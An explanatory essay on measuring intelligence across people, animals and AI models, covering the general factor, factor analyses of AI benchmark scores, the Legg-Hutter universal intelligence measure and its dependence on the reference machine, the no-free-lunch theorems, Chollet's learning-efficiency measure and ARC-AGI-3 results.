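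Many psychologists now use a hierarchy that includes both a general factor, *g*, and more specific abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. He put narrow skills, such as spelling, at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. Other researchers merged his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised, or acquired, knowledge. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy has about 16 broad abilities and has also become the basis of a proposed score for AGI. Horn did not believe in *g*, although the hierarchy is partly named after him.

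Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone with his 1983 theory of multiple intelligences. The current list has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist. He relied less on test scores than on cases where one ability is much stronger or weaker than the others, as in child prodigies and people with brain damage. If the eight are largely independent, tests of them should correlate weakly. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each intelligence. Most of the tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people were related to a general factor. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests were less closely related to it, but these depend partly on hearing, coordination or personality.

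Gardner replied that the tests favoured people who are good with words and logic, whatever they were supposed to measure. He may be right, but to show that the eight intelligences are independent, his supporters would have to design fairer tests and show that scores on them correlate weakly. Gardner's cases of brain damage are good evidence that a person can lose one ability and keep others, but this is compatible with a strong general factor.

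### A difference between people

The general factor describes how people differ. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no variance to analyse and no general factor, but nobody would be less intelligent as a result. So *g* can account for half the variance in a population's scores without making up half of each person's mind.

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. His IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. His case shows that memory and reasoning can be separate capacities within one person, even though they correlate across people.

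Because the general factor is calculated from differences in people's test scores, it captures little of what people have in common. Nearly everyone can learn a language, so this ability hardly contributes to differences in human scores, even though it is one of the largest differences between people and crows. A researcher can't place a crow on the human general factor just by giving it a low score, because the abilities that vary between species may not be the ones that vary between people, and they may not correlate in the same way.

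Researchers have looked for a separate general factor within other species, with mixed results. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that reported one in orangutans, dogs and deer, and other researchers have found one in mice. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017 and argued that rodents and primates show signs of general intelligence, though the findings varied between studies. The later analysis of Herrmann and colleagues' ape and child data found no general factor.

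In 2020, Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185. They warned that the usual statistical methods can make weak evidence look strong, and the formula above shows how. Three tests that correlate at 0.185 give a first component with 46% of the variance, which is similar to the human figure, but three unrelated tests would give 33%.

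The pattern may be stronger between species than within them. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species. This is some evidence for ranking primates on a single scale, but it covers only primates, and the experiments with apes and children show that particular skills don't always follow the pattern.

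### Factor studies of AI models

The same methods work for AI if researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. These factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text, together explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, though a second method gave a similar grouping. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so training may improve one ability while weakening another.

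Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, both well above the usual human figures. Beneath the general factor, they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. The structure they had expected, with four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, didn't fit the data.

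This general factor was strong partly because of the choice of tests. None of them was spatial, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. Half of the tests had more than 500 questions, and chance has less effect on the scores of long tests. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They called what they found "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure whether the models had intelligence or only something like expertise from study.

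Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of AI models. The median for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Epoch therefore combines 39 benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale. The method assumes a single scale, but Epoch checked this assumption and found that the index reproduces the models' actual scores well.

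Epoch AI also looked for variation in benchmark scores that the index misses. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance, and the second is barely distinguishable from noise. This second component separates models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The imbalance in skills seems to match what Anthropic was trying to build at the time.

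Studies from 2026 also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed leaderboard scores from July 2026 for 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate professional work or the use of software tools, and these did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

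Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the work benchmarks, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 81%. With the least accurate prediction methods, the average did better than the three factors. The small gain from using three factors doesn't really conflict with the earlier test, because a second dimension can be too weak to count as a separate factor in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly.

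Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI models has weakened over time. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date and analysed four of the benchmarks separately for each period. The first component's share was 92% among the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among the four released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specially for step-by-step reasoning. The last group is so small that the fall is weak evidence of a lasting change. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has a dominant factor.

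Krakauer also claims that general intelligence in these models suppresses specialised abilities. He subtracted the first component from the five benchmark scores and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. But we would expect roughly this result from the arithmetic alone. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code, so there do seem to be some narrower groupings beneath the general factor.

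Most of these benchmarks consist of text, so the factor may not extend to other kinds of tasks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined twelve benchmarks for "physical AI", which deals with the physical world. Across 32 models, the main component of those benchmarks correlated at 0.95 with the main component of general benchmarks. Yet general capability explained only about half of the agreement between individual physical benchmarks. Some pairs agreed because they tested the same specific ability.

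Scores on different benchmarks can also correlate for reasons unrelated to ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found cases where benchmarks with a similar format or scoring method correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. A model that is good at multiple-choice questions, for example, may do well on every test that uses them. People who design tests for humans have the same problem and deal with it by measuring each ability in several ways.

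### Size, training and release date

If we gave the same tests to children aged 4 to 16, their scores on different tests would correlate very strongly, because older children do better at nearly everything. The large general factor we extracted would mostly measure age. AI models differ far more in size and in the amount of computation used to train them than human brains differ from one another. The general factor in AI may therefore mostly measure how much training a model has had.

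*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) provides the main evidence for this. It analysed 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The first component held nearly 80% of the variance. Within each family, a model's position on it closely followed a straight line:

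capability ≈ *a* × log(training computation) + *b*

Multiplying the computation by ten therefore raised capability by about the same amount each time. The values of *a* and *b* differed between families because some developers get more capability from the same computation than others. A small model from an efficient family can match a larger one from a less efficient family, so computation alone doesn't determine a model's capability.

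*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tested the objection more directly on 19 language and reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. When Kearns statistically removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as strong as the correlation between human tests.

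Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences several underlying abilities, and rescaled the scores to allow for the way they flatten out near the top and bottom of a test. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving two large factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A version with the same rescaling but no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41% and 37%. The change therefore seems to have come from the rescaling, so it doesn't show that the general factor only reflected size.

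Leading developers now rarely publish the size of their models, so more recent studies adjust for release date instead. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models, this adjustment lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, it lowered the main factor's share of the common variance from 75% to 60%, though with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. Release date is a proxy for computation, data quality and training methods together, because newer models have improved in all three.

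The general factor is therefore not just a measure of size or date. That doesn't show that it measures a single ability, because models have other things in common. Developers train them on much of the same internet text, copy one another's methods and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Two models from a careful developer may both do well at law and chemistry because the developer collected good data on both.

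Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them only because developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics at the time. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although they might spend this money even if each kind of training also helped with other tasks.

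The general factor in AI models could reflect a common capacity, or it could result from developers improving many things at once. An experiment could separate these explanations better than any analysis of a leaderboard. Researchers could train one copy of a model further in mathematics only, leave another copy alone, and see whether the first also improved at law, planning and vision. Nobody can do this with people, because they can't be copied. Widespread improvement would be evidence for a common capacity, while improvement in mathematics alone would point towards the second explanation.

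### Measuring one model at a time

Another drawback of factor analysis is that its results depend on which models are in the sample. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac, who used different models and tests, found one strong factor and one weaker one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids this problem by measuring each model separately.

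Researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The AI model GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Two of the scales cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take, since both can make a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability.

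Zhou and colleagues measured a model's ability on one scale by selecting questions that placed no higher demand on any other scale, then plotting the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's score is the level at which it has an even chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of harder questions to a benchmark would lower the model's percentage of correct answers but should leave this score almost unchanged. Adding other models to the study wouldn't affect it.

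A model's levels on the 18 abilities form a profile that helps to explain its failures. For example, a model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, even though its third is far higher than the question requires. Across 15 models, predictions from the demand ratings were about as accurate as those from a method that needs much more computation on familiar kinds of question, and more accurate on benchmarks that the prediction system had not seen. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which took part in the research, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o.

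The models rank differently on different abilities. Very large models did best on knowledge, while models with special training in reasoning did better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other people's beliefs. Newer models generally beat older ones, but not on every ability. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but there is no reason to expect that current models rank the same on every ability.

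Some of the 18 scales correlate at more than 0.8 across the questions, so the information in the profile partly overlaps. It is also unclear whether level 4 in logic represents as much ability as level 4 in social understanding. Zhou and colleagues can say exactly where a model is strong or weak on each scale, but the number of scales and the steps on them depend partly on their design choices.

### A common factor and a jagged profile

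People who work with AI often call it jagged, meaning that it is very good at some things and very bad at others compared with a typical human. This seems to contradict the finding that a single factor explains most of the variation between models. Three invented models show why it doesn't:

| Model | Writing | Planning | Finding its way round a strange building |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 20 | 5 |
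| Second | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Third | 90 | 40 | 15 |

Every correlation between test scores is 1, so the first component accounts for all of the variance. Yet each model is far better at writing than at finding its way round a building. Factor analysis can't detect this because it first subtracts the average score on each test, which removes any weakness that all the models share.

Suppose a person scores 60 on all three tests. Her writing score puts her between the first and second models, but her score on either of the other tests puts her well above the third. We can't place her on the scale that ranks the models perfectly, because her scores don't fit the pattern the models share.

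A common factor and a jagged profile can therefore coexist, and the evidence suggests that they do in today's models. The factor is a good reason to call one language model more capable overall than another, especially when the gap between them is large. It gives much less support to a scale that also includes people, crows and slime moulds, because nobody has shown that abilities rise and fall together across that wider group as they do across language models.

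## Formal measures of intelligence for any possible system

A formal measure defines intelligence mathematically, so that a person, a crow and a chatbot could all be placed on a single scale, which correlations between test scores don't provide. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote a formula for their working definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

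### The Legg-Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, test or problem can take this form. Their formula is:

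Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
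- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", which is some universal computer chosen in advance.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

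There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. The weighting rewards agents that reason as most people do in this example.

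Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards the agent for switching between two buttons, one for guessing how a biased coin will land, and one is chess. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The agents are a general learner and a chess specialist.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
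| Coin | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Learner: 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.278

Specialist: 0.1/4 + 0.2/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.081

The learner wins easily, even though it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, is at the top of their scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where people would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for dealing with the human senses.

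This scale has no cut-off between intelligent and unintelligent agents. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever it does. Because the scale measures only results, a large enough lookup table like Block's could also score very well. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or by such a table.

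Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Joel Veness estimated it for some simple agents in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by testing them on a sample of environments, and got a sensible ranking. A more basic objection, raised in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that the weights make the score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes the measure usable, but someone has to choose the tasks and their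 weights.

### Changing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid that choice by letting complexity set the weights. But an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a machine has the rules of chess built in, a very short program is enough to describe chess. Suppose that on such a machine chess takes 2 bits and the button game takes 5, while the coin game still takes 3. The scores become:

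Learner: 0.8/32 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/4 = 0.125

Specialist: 0.1/32 + 0.2/8 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.278

The specialist is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a fixed program, so switching machines changes every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as unimportant for this reason, since a few extra bits make little difference for a very long file. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the bits are in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In 2007 they admitted that the ranking of agents could depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

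*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the weights given to environments can change an agent's score. It describes an environment where pressing one button first leads to the maximum reward forever and pressing the other leads to no reward forever. It then gives this environment 0.999 of the total weight and divides the remaining 0.001 among all environments in their original proportions. Every agent that presses the right button first scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every agent that presses the wrong one scores below 0.001. If the wrong button is the one AIXI presses first, this supposedly perfect agent scores close to the minimum. The same method can give a low score to any agent whose first action is predictable.

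Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent can score close to the maximum on the Legg-Hutter measure if the reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment, is chosen to suit it. The chosen machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops all reward once an agent does anything the favoured agent would not do. Even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum this way. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

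These machines are rigged, and any natural machine may give sensible results, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Dividing every ordinary weight by a thousand is equivalent to making every ordinary program about ten bits longer, so a rigged machine can still imitate an ordinary one with only about ten extra bits. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that a machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by seeing how easily universal machines imitate one another, and proved that the calculation has no stable answer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer, that a suitable class of machines can't allow arbitrary weights, but this still doesn't pick out one machine.

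### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some critics think a general measure of intelligence is hopeless because general intelligence is impossible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems of a certain type, if each problem counts equally.

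For example, a predictor might be given the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to guess the third. There are eight such sequences. After 00, the third digit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, and the same is true after 01, 10 and 11. Whatever rule the predictor follows, it will be right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

Now suppose that some sequences are more common than others. If 000 and 111 each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six a twelfth of the time each, a predictor that repeats the last digit is right two thirds of the time, and one that always switches is right a third of the time. If 010 and 101 are the common sequences instead, the two success rates are swapped.

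The theorems therefore prove that no method is better than the rest unless the problems have some structure, but they leave open whether the problems we face have it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) stresses that the proofs need a very strong assumption that problems lack structure, and that their practical relevance depends on what real problems are like. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if such an assumption held in our world, learning in general would be futile, which is plainly not our experience.

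The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it weights problems unequally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proved that some classification methods beat others when simple problems count for more, and *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proved the same for optimisation methods. But avoiding the theorems doesn't justify any particular set of weights. As the digits example shows, which method does best depends on which problems are common.

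Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems to argue that truly general AI isn't feasible. They also argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This second argument seems to assume that getting better at one task doesn't help with others. That assumption is doubtful, because learning to read helps with nearly everything else a child studies.

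Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing about people. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that generality comes in degrees.

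### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. He defined a system's intelligence instead as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In outline, his formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

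Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system already knows or has practised. The full measure also weights the tasks and accounts for the different ways a system could be trained on them.

Suppose two systems master the same game, which has a difficulty of 12 units, and both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. If the first needs 1 unit of experience and the second needs 10, then on Chollet's measure the first scores 12/(2 + 1) = 4 and the second scores 12/(2 + 10) = 1. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards quick learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward, but it doesn't penalise an agent for what it knew at the start. A lookup table could therefore score very highly on their measure. It would score zero on Chollet's, because its designers put in every answer and it never has to generalise.

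This disagreement matters for LLMs, which have learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Someone who measures intelligence by results will rate them more highly than someone who divides those results by the experience used to achieve them. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, and treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension, so a system can be highly intelligent and still learn slowly.

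Chollet limits his measure to roughly the range of tasks people can learn, and he accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This limited generality is harmless if the scope is clear, though Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction in terms. A measure of learning efficiency at human-like tasks can be precise, but we wouldn't learn much about an octopus from it.

### The ARC-AGI tests

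Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so that people and machines start from a similar position. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, observes that Chollet's formula plays no part in the test itself, since people design most of the items by hand and set the difficulty by human performance.

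AI systems eventually did well on the original puzzles, and the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, replaced them with harder ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of the 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24%.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it directly measures experience, one part of Chollet's formula. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public took the test beforehand, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

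Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Scores since then have depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* and the Astra report.

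| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | semi-private | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Scores on the public and semi-private games aren't strictly comparable, but performance has improved a great deal within a few months. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all, and players lose marks for solving a game slowly.

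Astra's two scores come from different reasoning settings, but that doesn't explain the gap. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The same model can therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on whether the harness keeps its train of thought. Henry Molaison, who reasoned well but couldn't form lasting memories, would presumably have struggled with a long game if he had only his own notes.

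In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and a model with a different harness follows a different rule. Astra's two scores therefore belong to two agents that share a model, and neither is the model's one real score. ARC Prize makes a similar but more practical distinction, in which the standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own software. The 99.9% figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

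Preserving the model's reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the human testers kept their memories between moves. In this setup, Astra at the maximum setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built tools such as a maze solver. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

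By this test, Astra learns new games at least as efficiently as people do. But the test measures only part of Chollet's formula. It counts actions within a game but not what the model learned in training, and nobody knows how much of that training was relevant. The same is true of the human testers' earlier experience, which for some presumably included a lot of video games. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says that saturating the test is not "proof of achieving AGI", because its games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

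### Answers to the charge of arbitrariness

Defenders of formal measures have several replies to the complaint that their choices are arbitrary. In one, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one because it was more useful. A definition of this kind isn't meant to be true, and should be judged by its similarity to the ordinary concept, its exactness, its simplicity and its fruitfulness in research. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly answers the charge of mere redefinition by arguing that its formula measures a real physical quantity whether or not intelligence is a natural kind.

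That is a reasonable defence of having a formal definition, but it doesn't favour any particular definition. Chen applies Carnap's criteria to six existing definitions and then proposes another, based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. Several definitions could meet the criteria about equally well and still rank systems differently.

Another reply is to keep only the results that hold on every reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for a theory of what observers should expect to see, where changing the machine alters the probabilities only within fixed limits. The same approach leaves no rankings of agents. One agent would rank above another whatever the weights only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has this advantage over any other across all computable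 environments, because for each agent there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rival.

Legg and Hutter now defend a more modest use of their measure. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that treats intelligence as a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence and beyond. The report describes its use of the score as "not literal" and uses it to show what happens as we judge systems on ever wider ranges of tasks, so it doesn't need an exact threshold for AGI. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be to train a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, and they would also allow giving more weight to tasks of human interest. Either change would make the measure more relevant to us, but it would lose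 one of its original attractions, its independence from a human point of view.

Hernández-Orallo openly accepts the human point of view and uses an LLM as the reference machine. In his test, models continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia". Each hint that lets the reference model continue a sequence correctly, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", has a score in bits. The score is low if the model assigns the hint's wording a high probability, and the model's working time adds a little to it. The item's difficulty depends on the lowest score. This measure predicted the results of twelve other models well, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. He admits that the test favours English and Western culture, and suggests changing the reference model to suit other cultures.

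He repeated the analysis with three reference models, so his results also show how much the choice of reference model matters when nobody is choosing one to get a particular result. The table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which some of the models he tested should still get two thirds of the items right.

| Model tested | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
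| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 119 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 116 | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The order of the three strongest models reverses when Phi-4 replaces either version of Qwen as the reference model. Some of this may be chance, since each reference model yielded only 32 to 51 usable items, and the items differed between reference models. But Haiku stays far behind those three and far ahead of OLMo in every column. Only the large differences between these models persist across reference machines that people might actually choose.

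## Intelligence as a profile, and the problem of combining its dimensions

A profile of separate scores doesn't need a reference machine or a set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should usually leave the scores separate, because they doubt that any one way of combining them is better than the others.

### Strange intelligence

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
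2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody has a definitive list of these kinds, or a definitive way to decide how much each should count.
4. So any single score for intelligence depends on arbitrary choices. It also throws away a lot of information if the abilities are only weakly correlated.
5. AI systems differ from people in how they are built and how they came about, so their strengths and weaknesses will probably form a pattern we aren't used to.

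They therefore expect AI to be "strange intelligence", better than any person at some things, worse than most people at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. They treat familiarity as a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and a machine might act as we do while working differently inside. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed human ability in some areas and fall well short in others. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to behave like a person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

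In support of premise 3, they imagine someone who divides all cognitive work into types of task, gives each type a weight and calculates a total. A system might score 3.56 for intelligence on Model X, but there would always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gave it a very different score. For example, it is unclear whether making out objects in a cluttered room belongs in the same total as solving verbal puzzles. Vision of this kind takes very complex processing, and leaving it out would exclude a large part of what most people's brains do.

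Premise 3 doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If nearly all plausible weightings rank two systems the same way, we don't need to know which weighting is correct to compare them.

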